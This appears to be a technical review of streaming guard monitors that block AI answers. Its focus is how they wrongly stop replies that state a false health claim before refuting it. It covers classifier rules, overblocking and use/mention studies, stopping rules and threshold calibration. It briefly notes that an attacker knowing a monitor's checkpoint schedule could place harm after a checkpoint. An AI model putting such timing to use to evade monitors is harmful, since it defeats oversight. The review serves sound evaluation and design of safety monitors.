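Guard models, the classifiers that developers release for moderating prompts and answers, come with lists of forbidden content. Most categories concern dangerous instructions, hate or sexual material, and only some cover false claims. Yu and colleagues, who built the StreamSafe dataset, publish nearly the same definitions as the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a safety classifier with a category for misinformation. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reproduces the categories of Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh and Varshney, 2025) sets out 12 main hazard categories and nine finer ones for NVIDIA. NVIDIA's published prompt for a later guard model lists 23 categories.

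| Rules | Words on false claims | Do they cover "mRNA vaccines change your DNA"? | Exemption for quoting or refuting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | "Deliberate" invention or spreading of falsehoods about history, public figures or what governments do; "misinformation regarding ethics" | Probably not | None stated |
| StreamSafe | The same political wording; "ethically harmful misinformation" | Possibly | None specific to false claims |
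| Llama Guard 3 Vision | "Verifiably false information injuring reputation"; a separate category for elections | No | None stated |
| GLiGuard | "Demonstrably false claims presented as fact", including health claims | Yes | Implied by "presented as fact" |
| NVIDIA's later guard | "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy", with no definition in the prompt | Probably | None stated |
| OpenAI's moderation categories and Azure's harm categories | None | No | Not needed |

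GLiGuard's wording suits the vaccine example best because it names health misinformation and excludes a finished refutation, which does not present the myth as fact. But when a classifier checks a partial answer, the model may not have written the correction yet. After its first sentence, the vaccine reply does present the myth as fact. If it began "A common myth is that mRNA vaccines change your DNA", it would not present the myth as fact at any point.

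The word "deliberate" in the Qwen3Guard and StreamSafe rules should also exempt refutations, since rejecting a claim is not deliberately spreading it. But a strict reading would exempt honest mistakes too, and a classifier cannot detect the purpose behind a sentence.

StreamSafe also has a general exemption, under which annotators label a prefix safe if it discusses a safety-relevant topic "without actionable harmful assistance". That test works for weapons, where the danger lies in the instructions, but less well for a myth, which can mislead people without helping them to do anything. HaloGuard 2.0 has a similar limitation because Lenin and colleagues instruct it to treat academic and defensive framing as safe and "operational uplift" (practical help with causing harm) as unsafe. Neither a refutation nor a defence of the vaccine myth offers such help, so that criterion does not distinguish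 them.

Llama Guard 3 Vision has a category for specialised advice, which includes medical advice. This category could flag both true and false answers about vaccines, so an operator who turns it on should check whether it flags accurate health information.

A rule on false claims makes a large practical difference to what a guard stops. The Qwen team tested guards on 4,038 Chinese-language answers about politically sensitive topics, half of them harmful. The largest streaming version of Qwen3Guard reached an F1 of 90.9%, while seven guards from other developers scored between 17.5% and 46.5%. Qwen built this test in-house, so the low scores are probably due more to different rules than to poor classifiers. A guard without a rule on false claims will seldom stop either a refutation or a defence of the false claim.

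Operators can run Qwen3Guard in "loose" mode, which treats its "controversial" label as safe. This could keep the monitor from blocking an answer that has stated a false claim but not yet refuted it, but it would probably also let through many more false claims about politics and history. On the political test, loose mode cut the streaming monitor's F1 from 90.9% to 70.5%.

An operator could also write an exemption for answers that state a false claim in order to correct it. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) keeps the Aegis 2.0 categories but accepts a custom policy that lists allowed and disallowed behaviour. NVIDIA tested custom policies in five settings, including book publishing and film production, and the scores ranged from 0.72 to 1.00. Having the model reason before its verdict raised the score in three settings and lowered it in one. None of the five settings concerned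 false claims, so an operator would have to test such an exemption before relying on it.

Social media platforms have faced the same problem with counterspeech, in which users challenge hateful or misleading posts. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* that TikTok's rules against harassment exempt "non-harassing counter speech". Facebook's guidelines advise publishers on how to word counterspeech so that the platform does not mistake it for hate speech, which suggests that a written exemption does not guarantee correct classification.

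### Use and mention

Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Vaccines save lives" uses the word "vaccines" to talk about vaccines, whereas "'Vaccines' has eight letters" mentions the word to talk about the word itself. The distinction also applies to whole statements. A person who sincerely writes "mRNA vaccines change your DNA" uses the statement, while a person who writes "The claim that mRNA vaccines change your DNA is false" only mentions it.

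Careful writers mark a mention with quotation marks, italics or a phrase such as "the claim that", but informal writing often omits these signs. The opening sentence of the vaccine reply has none, and only the second sentence shows that the first was a mention. Until the second sentence appears, even a classifier that could perfectly distinguish mentions from assertions would lack the information to do so.

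The distinction between asserting a false claim and mentioning it does not protect a reply in which the model corrects its own mistake, because the reply's opening sentence asserts the claim. An operator who wants to let such replies finish needs a rule about retractions as well as one about mentions.

### How often classifiers flagged refutations in 2024

Gligorić and colleagues assembled 1,826 pairs of hateful or misleading statements and replies that challenge them. The misleading statements came from social media, and the replies to them were partly real posts and partly texts that recruited participants wrote for an earlier study. The longest run of words that a reply shared with the statement it challenged averaged 3.44 words, so the replies repeated some of the language they opposed.

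The researchers gave language models two tasks. In one, the model decided whether a text used or mentioned the harmful language. In the other, it decided whether the text was itself misinformation or hate speech, as a moderation system would. For the second task they also tested several specialised classifiers. These were the results for misinformation:

| Classifier | Refutations flagged as misinformation | Misinformation missed |
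|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.21% | 8.02% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.11% | 13.85% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 26.12% | 19.44% |
| RoBERTa fake-news model | 97.93% | 5.10% |

The RoBERTa model had a low miss rate only because it flagged almost everything. It flagged about 95% of the misinformation and about 98% of the refutations, so it was slightly more likely to flag a correction than the claim being corrected. GPT-4 did much better but still flagged one refutation in ten, even though it could read each one to the end.

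GPT-4 did worse when Gligorić and colleagues asked it directly to distinguish use from mention, mistaking 23.44% of the replies to misinformation for uses. GPT-3.5 Turbo made that mistake only 8.05% of the time, but it also labelled half of the real misinformation as mentions, so its low error rate reflects a bias towards answering "mention".

Both models wrongly flagged replies more often when they had also mistaken a mention for a use. Across misinformation and hate speech together, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.78% of the replies that it had mistaken for uses and 4.54% of those that it had correctly identified as mentions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 28.31% and 14.44%. Confusing use with mention may cause wrongful flags, or some replies may simply be hard to classify on any task. Correctly identifying a mention also did not always prevent a model from flagging it.

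### Words that make a refutation look like misinformation

Gligorić and colleagues compared the words in the replies that each model flagged with those in the replies it let through. The words most typical of the replies GPT-4 wrongly flagged included "vaccine", "gene", "mRNA", "DNA" and "change", which cover all of the claim "mRNA vaccines change your DNA" except "your". The researchers suspect that safety training against health disinformation has made the models more likely to flag text containing these terms, regardless of how it uses them.

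Replies that GPT-4 let through were more likely to contain blunt words such as "fake", "lies", "misleading" and "false", while those it wrongly flagged were more likely to contain "please", "wrong" and "correct". This suggests that polite corrections are more likely to be wrongly flagged than angry ones, which is a problem for AI services because their models usually correct people politely. The vaccine reply does contain "false", one of the words more common in the replies GPT-4 let through.

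Quotation marks did not help. GPT-4 flagged 25% of the misinformation replies that contained them and 9.84% of the rest. Gligorić and colleagues think that writers use quotation marks to distance themselves from especially severe language, which then triggers the classifier. The evidence is weak, however. The three language models flagged exactly 25%, 30% and 45% of the replies with quotation marks, which suggests that there were only about 20 such replies.

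### Teaching a model the distinction

Gligorić and colleagues then tried to reduce the errors by changing GPT-4's prompt. In one version, they explained the difference between use and mention and stated that mentioning misinformation does not make a text misinformation. In another, they gave worked examples. In a third, they combined the explanation and examples with an instruction to reason step by step before answering.

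| Prompt | Refutations flagged | Misinformation caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.21% | 91.98% |
| With the explanation | 7.33% | 89.57% |
| With the examples | 5.28% | 86.09% |
| With both, and step-by-step reasoning | 4.18% | 89.57% |

The combined prompt cut wrongful flags by more than half, but the model missed slightly more misinformation. This drop is better evidence than the overlap in errors that confusing use with mention causes wrongful flags, because the researchers directly changed the information given to the model about use and mention.

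The trade is worthwhile if most answers that state a myth go on to refute it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 such answers refute the myth and 100 defend it. At the original rates, a classifier would flag about 92 refutations and 92 defences, so half of its flags would be correct. With the combined prompt, it would flag about 38 refutations and 90 defences, so 70% of its flags would be correct.

Step-by-step reasoning is hard to fit into a monitor that has to keep up with a streamed answer. HaloGuard 2.0 scores each token and writes no reasoning. SentGuard writes a short explanation, but Yu and colleagues put the verdict first to let the system act on it immediately, so the explanation cannot improve the verdict. Monitors like these have to learn during training to tell a refutation from the claim it refutes.

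GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are also several generations old, and stronger models may well make fewer of these mistakes. But many operators run small, fast classifiers as monitors, so evidence about those classifiers is more useful here than evidence about the best chatbots.

### Evidence on newer guards

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that guards still fail to distinguish discussing something harmful from endorsing it, though most of these studies concern hate speech or dangerous requests. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and to Perspective, a service from Google's sister company Jigsaw. All five flagged too much counterspeech, and they often relied on words for social groups, such as "black", as a sign of hate. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better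 overall. The services also missed hate expressed in coded language, as one would expect from classifiers that depend on particular words.

The error analysis in *GLiGuard* describes the same confusion in a model whose rules are well worded. The researchers found in a sample of its mistakes that it sometimes treated the mention of a sensitive subject as an endorsement of harmful behaviour. These were prompts rather than answers, and the researchers blamed many of the other apparent errors on doubtful labels in the test data. Still, writing "presented as fact" into a rule does not ensure that the classifier checks how the text presents a claim.

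General-purpose language models vary widely as moderators. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a range of models on the same items from seven safety tests, about half of them harmless. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini flagged 9.7% but missed 19.4% of the harmful ones, and OLMo-2-7B flagged 9.8% but missed 54%. A model can therefore raise few false alarms because it rarely flags anything. Dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but several missed more of the harmful content that fell outside their documented rules.

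One comparison in Hu's results is weak evidence that reasoning helps. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason from DeepSeek-R1 flagged 16.5% of the harmless items, compared with 85% without that training, though its misses rose from 7.7% to 20.8%. That fits the benefit Gligorić and colleagues found from step-by-step prompts, but the extra training changed more than the model's ability to reason.

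### Guards that judge the question instead of the answer

A guard can also fail to recognise a refutation because its verdict depends too little on the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. An early version of HaloGuard 2.0 flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe answer, which should have happened occasionally if its verdicts depended on the answers, even unreliably. Lenin and colleagues concluded that it was classifying the prompt, the only thing the two answers shared. On the harmful answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

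The cause was the training data, in which almost 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from their first token. The guard could therefore do well in training without processing much of each answer. A guard that used only the start of an answer could not separate a refutation of the vaccine myth from a defence of it. Given replies to "Write a post warning parents that mRNA vaccines change DNA", it might flag both the post and a polite explanation of why the claim is wrong.

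Lenin and colleagues improved the guard with about 106,000 further answers, pairing every safe answer with an unsafe one to the same prompt. Two of their failed attempts are instructive for anyone who wants to train a monitor on refutations:

- They relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. False positives halved, but recall fell by 17 points, because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe.
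- They took the safe and unsafe answers in each pair from different language models. Accuracy on the pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but F1 on six public tests rose by only 0.16 points. Part of the apparent success probably came from recognising each model's writing style.

By the same logic, adding many refutations of vaccine myths to the training data could teach a monitor to treat any answer about vaccines as safe. Each refutation would need a counterpart, written by the same model, that states the myth in the same words and then defends it.

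Existing training pairs seldom do this. To stop Qwen3Guard from treating ordinary words as dangerous, its designers paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake". The pair teaches the guard that "make" is harmless, but both questions use their words in the ordinary way, so the guard doesn't learn to recognize words that are only being mentioned. The pairs in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an earlier prompt guard from the same team, come closer. They keep the dangerous topic and vocabulary and change only the intent, for example by putting the topic in an educational or journalistic setting. According to the HaloGuard report, keyword-based classifiers block many legitimate requests from people such as teachers, journalists and historians.

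### What XSTest measures

Developers usually check for overblocking with XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024. It has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" (that is, stop a running program), and 200 similar prompts that are unsafe. A model that refuses the safe prompts is reacting to their wording rather than their meaning. Guard developers test classifiers on answers with the same set of mostly safe XSTest answers that Kavumba and colleagues used for StreamGuard.

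Current guards do fairly well on these answers. HaloGuard 2.0 flagged 5.4% of the safe ones, or about 20, compared with 14.1% for the version before the corrective training. Yu and colleagues revealed the answers one sentence at a time to eight guards and language models. The share of safe answers flagged at some point ranged from 3.8% for Qwen3Guard's streaming version to 15.2% for Llama Guard 3. Their own monitor, SentGuard, flagged 4.6%. In the separate test by Kavumba and colleagues, the forecasting monitor StreamGuard flagged 4.5%.

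These results show little about how guards handle refuting answers. An explanation of how to end a computer program contains no harmful statement, so a classifier can learn to allow it by learning that "kill" has more than one meaning. The vaccine reply does contain a false statement, and every word in that statement has its usual meaning. A guard could therefore allow every safe XSTest answer and still flag every myth that an answer states in order to refute it. A guard could also do badly on XSTest and still allow the vaccine reply because it has no rule on false claims.

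XSTest can also understate how often a guard flags other harmless text. HaloGuard 2.0 flagged 27.0% of the safe answers in the Aegis 2.0 test, five times its rate on XSTest, and the corrective training had barely reduced the Aegis 2.0 rate. Some of these flags may be defensible. When Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of the guard, they attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the tests and 18.1% to differences between the tests' rules and their own.

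Other common tests have similar gaps. None of the seven that Hu combined was designed around answers that state a false claim and then correct it. XSTest and WildGuard supply users' prompts, Ethics supplies descriptions of actions, and ToxiGen supplies statements about social groups. BeaverTails pairs questions with answers, but its labels apply to the whole exchange.

### The missing direct test

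No published study appears to have measured how often streaming monitors stop answers that state a false claim before refuting it. The closest tests each lack something essential:

| Test | Do the texts repeat a false claim in order to refute it? | Does the classifier judge unfinished text? |
|---|---|---|
| Gligorić and colleagues' replies to misinformation | Yes | No |
| XSTest answers, as Yu and colleagues revealed them | No | Yes |
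| Lenin and colleagues' matched pairs | No | Yes |

A fourth test, described in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), used a guard that read harmful answers one sentence at a time. It interrupted 95% of them before they finished, typically 7% of the way through. The researchers explain that harmful answers reveal their content in the first sentence or two. Many refutations also state the myth that early, so the guard might stop them too. The test didn't measure how often this would happen, because every answer in it was harmful.

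When the same guard set aside the half of its cases in which it was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. The researchers suggest referring the uncertain cases elsewhere, but a streaming monitor could instead wait for the next sentence. Waiting might help with an ambiguous opening such as "Some people say that", but it would help less with "mRNA vaccines change your DNA", because a classifier may be highly confident that this sentence is false.

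Gligorić and colleagues' figures allow a rough guess at the result of a direct test. One of their refutations begins "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate." If this is cut off after "therapy", it still contains the words "The claim that", which could lead a classifier that distinguishes use from mention to let the answer continue. GPT-4 misclassified 10% of complete refutations with the original prompt and 4% with the best one. Those rates are a reasonable starting point for answers cut off this way, though the true rates would probably be higher without the words "is inaccurate".

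The vaccine reply contains no such sign by the end of its first sentence. To a classifier, that sentence looks like real misinformation, and GPT-4 flagged 92% of real misinformation with the original prompt and 90% with the best one. Those texts were social media posts, which often contain other signs of a conspiracy theory, so GPT-4 might flag a single plain sentence in reply to a question considerably less often. But teaching GPT-4 to distinguish use from mention hardly changed how often it flagged claims that looked like uses. Better classifiers should therefore help most with answers that introduce the myth as a myth. When an answer opens with the bare claim, the monitor needs either more text or a good prediction of what the model will write next.

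## How repeated checking multiplies false stops

A streaming monitor checks an answer repeatedly as the model writes it, and each check can flag a good answer by mistake. Under the simplest stopping rule, a single wrong flag ends the answer. A classifier that does well when it judges each finished answer once can therefore still stop many good answers when it is used as a streaming monitor.

### The arithmetic of repeated checks

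Suppose a monitor wrongly flags an acceptable prefix with probability p, and its mistakes at different checks are independent. An acceptable answer survives one check with probability 1 − p and all n checks with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of a false stop is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.5%, the formula gives:

| Checks | Chance of a false stop |
|---|---|
| 1 (the finished answer only) | 0.5% |
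| 16 (every chunk of an average 160-token answer) | 8% |
| 160 (every token of the same answer) | 55% |
| 1,600 (every token of an answer ten times as long) | 99.97% |

To keep the total risk at 0.5% over 160 independent checks, the monitor could afford only one mistake in about 32,000 checks.

### Why real checks are correlated

Neighbouring prefixes differ by only one token or one chunk, so a monitor tends to score them alike. Wei and colleagues show a benign answer of 424 tokens whose risk score never rose above 0.0036. If each token were checked independently with a 0.5% chance of a false stop, an answer of that length would have an 88% chance of being stopped.

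Lenin and colleagues found that false positives cluster in particular answers. In an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0, 37.4% of false positives came within the first three tokens. The score at the first token was 0.59 for the safe answers that the guard flagged and 0.24 for those it let through. One token contains almost no information about an answer, so the difference must come from the prompt, which stays the same at every check.

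Correlation of this kind makes false stops rarer than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, the monitor gives the same result at every check, and the risk stays at p regardless of the number of checks. In a milder case, suppose 95% of acceptable answers are never wrongly flagged, while the other 5% are wrongly flagged at a tenth of their checks. The average error rate per check is still 0.5%, but the share of answers stopped is 4% after 16 checks and 5% after 160. The risk could exceed the formula's prediction only if a flag at one check made flags at other checks less likely, which is implausible when the checks cover overlapping text.

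Even if the monitor wrongly stops only 5% of answers, an answer that refutes a false claim is likely to be among them. Its wrong flags occur in the correction gap, between the claim and its correction, where the error rate could be 50% or 90% even if the average over all text is 0.5%. Extra checks on the harmless paragraphs that follow add little risk. The risk depends mainly on whether any check falls in the gap and on how the monitor scores a false claim that has not yet been corrected.

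### The same models on finished and unfinished answers

The formula also assumes that a monitor is as accurate on a prefix as on a finished answer. Li and colleagues tested this by training several language models to classify complete answers, then running each model on the finished answer and, separately, on every prefix as the answer grew. For the prefix runs, they used their delay-k rule, which stops an answer at its kth flag, and chose the best k from 1 to 10 on separate data. The prefix results already include some protection against stray flags.

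| Classifier | Benign answers passed when judged whole | Benign answers passed when judged by prefix | Harmful answers caught, whole | Harmful answers caught, by prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 96.92% | 90.70% | 95.95% | 96.46% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 96.80% | 87.57% | 94.54% | 90.57% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.15% | 79.19% | 98.28% | 98.67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.29% | 63.18% | 92.28% | 98.44% |
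| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | Not applicable | 97.72% | Not applicable | 97.19% |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrongly stopped 37% of benign answers when it judged prefixes and 7% when it judged complete answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model performed best on complete answers, but its false stops rose elevenfold when it judged prefixes. A good score on complete answers is therefore a poor guide to how a classifier will behave in a stream.

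The purpose-trained monitor in the last row also checks every token and is built on the same 7-billion-parameter base model, but it stopped only 2.3% of benign answers. Repeated checking alone therefore cannot explain the 37%. Most of those false stops probably came from giving unfinished text to a classifier trained only on finished text.

The 97.72% figure does not apply to answers that refute a false claim, because filtering may have removed many refutations from both the test and training data in Li and colleagues' dataset.

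### Streaming false-positive rates

Yu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on guards that developers already use. Their StreamSafe test contains 683 safe answers and 517 unsafe or uncertain ones. They revealed each answer one chunk at a time.

| Guard | F1 on finished answers | Safe answers flagged at one or more prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 91.8% | 59.41% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 95.3% | 45.39% |
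| WildGuard-7B | 95.4% | 45.15% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 91.0% | 27.06% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | Not reported | 12.59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 7.35% |

With 517 unsafe answers to catch, an F1 score of 95.3% on finished answers means a guard wrongly flagged at most about 51 safe answers, or 7.5% of them. Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen flagged 310 safe answers when it checked them piece by piece, at least six times as many.

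SentGuard averaged 7.41% over five tests. Its rate on StreamSafe was about 4.8%, as implied by that average and its results on the other four tests, but it has an advantage there because it was trained on the same kind of data. Its worst result was 15.20%, on Safe-RLHF.

Other guards also stop many safe answers. HaloGuard 2.0 flagged 14.3% of the safe answers in six English tests combined. The guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* interrupted 28.5% of safe answers at a low threshold, which its designers chose to catch harm early. They would use a higher threshold where false positives matter more.

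### Why ordinary traffic would give different rates

Test designers choose difficult material. Yu and colleagues built part of StreamSafe by writing simulated harmful requests and collecting safe and unsafe answers to them. They took the rest from Aegis 2.0, a public collection of safety-related conversations. Safe answers in such tests are often refusals or careful explanations of dangerous subjects, whereas most chatbot users ask about harmless ones. The rates on these tests therefore probably overstate how often the same guards would stop ordinary answers.

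StreamSafe is also unusual in that its answers include the model's reasoning as well as its final reply. Lenin and colleagues point out that a model may reason about a harmful request for several hundred tokens before declining it. A guard that checks only the start of this reasoning is given the harmful idea without the refusal. This may be why Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen flagged 45% of safe answers on StreamSafe but only 5% on XSTest and 8% on WildGuardTest. An answer that states a false claim before correcting it also puts the objectionable part first, so the StreamSafe figures are a useful warning even though the test is not about false claims.

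The datasets also differ from ordinary traffic in their share of unsafe answers, which is 57% in BeaverTails, 55% in Safe-RLHF and 43% in StreamSafe, but about 17% in WildGuardTest and XSTest. This share affects what fraction of a monitor's flags are correct, though it doesn't directly change the false-positive rate, which counts only safe answers. If a monitor caught every unsafe answer and wrongly flagged 7.41% of the safe ones, 91% of its flags would be correct on StreamSafe's mix, but only about 34% would be correct in the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, where 3.66% of answers were harmful.

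### Waiting for more than one flag

The simplest remedy is to stop the answer only after several flags. This works very well when errors are independent. The middle column below uses the earlier example of a monitor with a 0.5% error rate.

The last column shows the results of the same rules for an answer that opens with the vaccine reply. The reply's false claim ends at token 7, and its refutation becomes clear at token 23. Assuming the monitor flags every prefix from token 7 until the refutation is clear, it raises 16 flags in a row.

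| Stopping rule | False stops in a 160-token answer with independent errors | Where the vaccine answer stops |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 55% | Token 7 |
| Two flags anywhere | 19% | Token 8 |
| Four flags anywhere | 0.9% | Token 10 |
| Two flags in a row | 0.4% | Token 8 |
| One flag, with checks only at tokens 50, 100 and 150 | 1.5% | It does not stop |

Requiring four flags almost eliminates random false stops, but it delays the stop in the vaccine answer by only three tokens, so the reader still sees the myth without its correction. The operator would have to require at least 17 flags to let this answer through.

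Li and colleagues found that a higher k raised precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. Since 44% of the answers in their dataset are harmful, these figures imply that false stops fell from roughly 15% of benign answers to 1.5%, while missed harmful answers rose from 1% to 9%. If only 3.66% of answers were harmful, the same change in error rates would raise precision from about 20% to about 70%. A higher k therefore greatly benefits an operator with mostly harmless traffic, though readers also see more of each harmful answer before it stops.

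Delay-k does especially badly on long refutations because it adds up flags over the whole answer. If an answer debunks ten myths and the monitor flags one word in each, the total reaches ten, even if the answer clearly rejects every claim.

Requiring consecutive flags avoids that accumulation of false stops. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls its two-in-a-row rule "debouncing", an engineering term for ignoring brief, accidental signals. But the flags on a false sentence persist. If a monitor reacts to keywords, as Fang and colleagues suspect, the keyword is still in the prefix when the next token arrives, so the monitor can flag it again.

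Lenin and colleagues warn that a rule requiring a long run of high scores can never catch a very short harmful answer. Standard tests contain few such answers, so their results barely reflect this failure. To catch such answers, the English version of HaloGuard 2.0 also stops at a single token with a very high score. The multilingual version has no such exception and needs three high scores in a row, so it cannot flag an answer of one or two tokens.

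An operator can also ask a second classifier to confirm each flag. *PGuard* describes a design in which a fast monitor scores everything and passes only flagged text to a slower guard that reasons about it. If the second guard wrongly confirmed one false flag in ten, a false-stop rate of 45% would fall to 4.5%. The second guard would help less with answers that go on to correct a false claim if it read the same prefix as the monitor, because the correction would still be missing. It would be more likely to clear these answers if it waited for the next sentence.

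### Checking at only a few points

Checking an answer fewer times gives a monitor fewer chances to stop it by mistake. Mishra and colleagues outline a monitor that scores an answer at a few chosen checkpoints and stops it at the first one that raises an alarm. Their October 2026 study supports the idea indirectly, because their five classifiers kept most of their performance when they saw only the first 30% of an answer. Llama Guard, the best of the five, scored about 0.78 on the study's accuracy measure after 30% of an answer and 0.885 after all of it. Four of the five made most of their gains by the 10% mark.

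The study did not measure false stops. It kept the alarm threshold that worked best on finished answers, and Mishra and colleagues say this penalizes short prefixes. A live monitor would have to check at fixed token counts, such as 50 and 100, because an answer's length is unknown until the model finishes it.

Delaying the first checkpoint can help a refuting answer by avoiding a check during the correction gap. In a 160-token answer that opens with the vaccine reply, a checkpoint at 10% would fall at token 16, in the middle of the gap. A first checkpoint at 30% would fall at token 48, well after the refutation. As with long chunks, a myth later in the answer could still end just before a checkpoint.

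Checking less often can expose readers to more harmful text. With checks every 48 tokens and no buffer, a reader could see up to 48 tokens of it before the next check. Mishra and colleagues note that an attacker who knew the schedule could delay the harm until after a checkpoint. They suggest holding back the opening tokens until the first check. The monitor can check less often without losing context, since some versions of PGuard can output a score only at intervals while still processing every token in between.

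### Training on unfinished answers

The Streaming Content Monitor's results suggest that training on partial text can prevent most of the false stops that finished-answer classifiers cause. On all five datasets in Yu and colleagues' tests of two guards from the Qwen team, the streaming version flagged fewer safe answers than the finished-answer version, but it also caught fewer unsafe answers within the first six sentences. On WildGuardTest, false positives fell from 7.93% to 4.00%, while detection within six sentences fell from 79.58% to 67.25%. Some of the reduction in false positives therefore came from the streaming version being less likely to flag any answer, safe or unsafe.

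Yu and colleagues also trained SentGuard with and without partial answers. Training on them greatly improved early detection, but the published comparison doesn't include false-positive rates, so it doesn't show whether this training made false stops rarer.

The benefit for refuting answers depends on which prefixes the training includes. From each safe answer, Yu and colleagues take the full text and one early prefix, which ends at a random point within the first six chunks or the first half of the answer, whichever is shorter. If an answer of 12 or more chunks opened with the vaccine myth, the chosen prefix would be the myth alone only one time in six. Otherwise, the monitor would not be directly taught that an acceptable answer can begin this way. Designers could fix this by always including the prefix that ends with the false claim, but the monitor could still learn only how often such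 openings lead to a refutation.

### Controlling the error rate over the whole answer

An operator can choose the total rate of false stops first, then set the threshold to match. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) explains how to do this for AI agents that carry out tasks in steps. A monitor raises an alarm on an answer exactly when its highest score for that answer crosses the threshold. The operator can therefore run the monitor over a set of acceptable answers without stopping any, record the highest score for each, and set the threshold so that only 5% of these scores exceed it. This requires no assumption about how the checks are correlated, because each highest score reflects every check on that answer.

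A small sample could give a misleading threshold, so Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, add a correction. If the monitor flags a share R of n acceptable answers, they require

(n × R + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ the target rate.

With 999 acceptable answers and a target of 5%, the threshold may flag at most 49 of them. This keeps the expected false-stop rate within 5% as long as future answers resemble the sample. The guarantee no longer holds if real answers are longer or cover different subjects. A stricter version also limits the chance that an unlucky sample produces a threshold whose false-stop rate exceeds the target. For 95% confidence, Sadhuka and colleagues' formula requires at least 59 acceptable answers for a 5% limit and 598 for a 0.5% limit.

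Schirmer and colleagues tested this on answers from Li and colleagues' dataset, using scores from the Streaming Content Monitor. The false-alarm rate stayed within the target, and their monitor caught nearly all the harmful answers. When they used Llama Guard's scores on conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies, their monitor caught fewer than 80% of the harmful ones. A statistical guarantee limits false stops, but the monitor then misses more harmful answers if the classifier is weak.

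In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) set thresholds in a similar way for monitors meant to warn of endless repetition before it starts. They choose a "false-alarm budget", the largest share of healthy answers that may ever raise an alarm, and publish thresholds for budgets of 1%, 5% and 10%. They add that an operator worried about harmful content may prefer to limit missed failures instead.

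A full sequential test goes further and weighs the evidence as it accumulates. After each check, it calculates

M = (probability of the scores so far if the answer is bad) ÷ (probability of the same scores if it is good).

M starts at 1, rises when the scores look more typical of bad answers and falls when they look more typical of good ones. If the probabilities used to calculate M are exactly right, Ville's inequality guarantees that M reaches 1/α in at most a share α of good answers, however many checks there are. To limit false stops to 5% of good answers, the monitor would stop an answer when M reached 20.

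In practice, designers have to estimate the probabilities from data. In one test by Schirmer and colleagues, on mathematical reasoning, a version using Ville's inequality exceeded its 5% and 10% targets. They also found that simple thresholds usually raised alarms earlier than the sequential tests. In Sadhuka and colleagues' work on agents' tasks, however, the sequential test stopped failures sooner than a threshold on the raw scores. Schirmer and colleagues' evidence is closer to streamed chatbot answers, so an operator could reasonably start with a simple threshold.

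Neither method automatically protects refuting answers, because both limit only the average rate of false stops across all acceptable answers. If 2% of acceptable answers state a myth before refuting it, a monitor could stop every one of them and still meet a 5% limit.

The operator can address this by setting a separate limit for answers that state a false claim. Suppose that half of all bad answers, but only 1% of all good ones, score 0.85 after the first sentence. M is then 50, and the sequential test stops the vaccine reply at once. Now suppose the operator estimates the probabilities only from answers that open with a bare myth. A score of 0.85 should be equally common among those that go on to refute the myth and those that defend it, because both begin with the same kind of text. M stays at 1, and the test continues to the next words. For this, the operator needs several hundred labelled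 examples of such answers and a reliable way to recognise them as they appear. A defence of the myth also stays on the screen until its scores begin to differ from those of a refutation.

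## What readers keep when the correction never arrives

No published study appears to have tested what people believe after a monitor halts or withdraws an AI answer. But psychologists have run similar experiments in which they show people a false claim and leave out the correction. Their results give a rough measure of how much a false stop harms the reader.

### A false claim that nobody corrects

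People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, and later rate the truth of a mix of those statements and new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs of publication bias, they estimated that repeated statements were rated about 0.37 standard deviations higher than new ones (g = 0.37). The effect is small, but it occurs for both true and false statements, and even among people who know the relevant facts. However, repetition does not reliably make very implausible claims more believable.

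In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions. A halted answer exposes readers to the myth only once, but some will already have seen it elsewhere.

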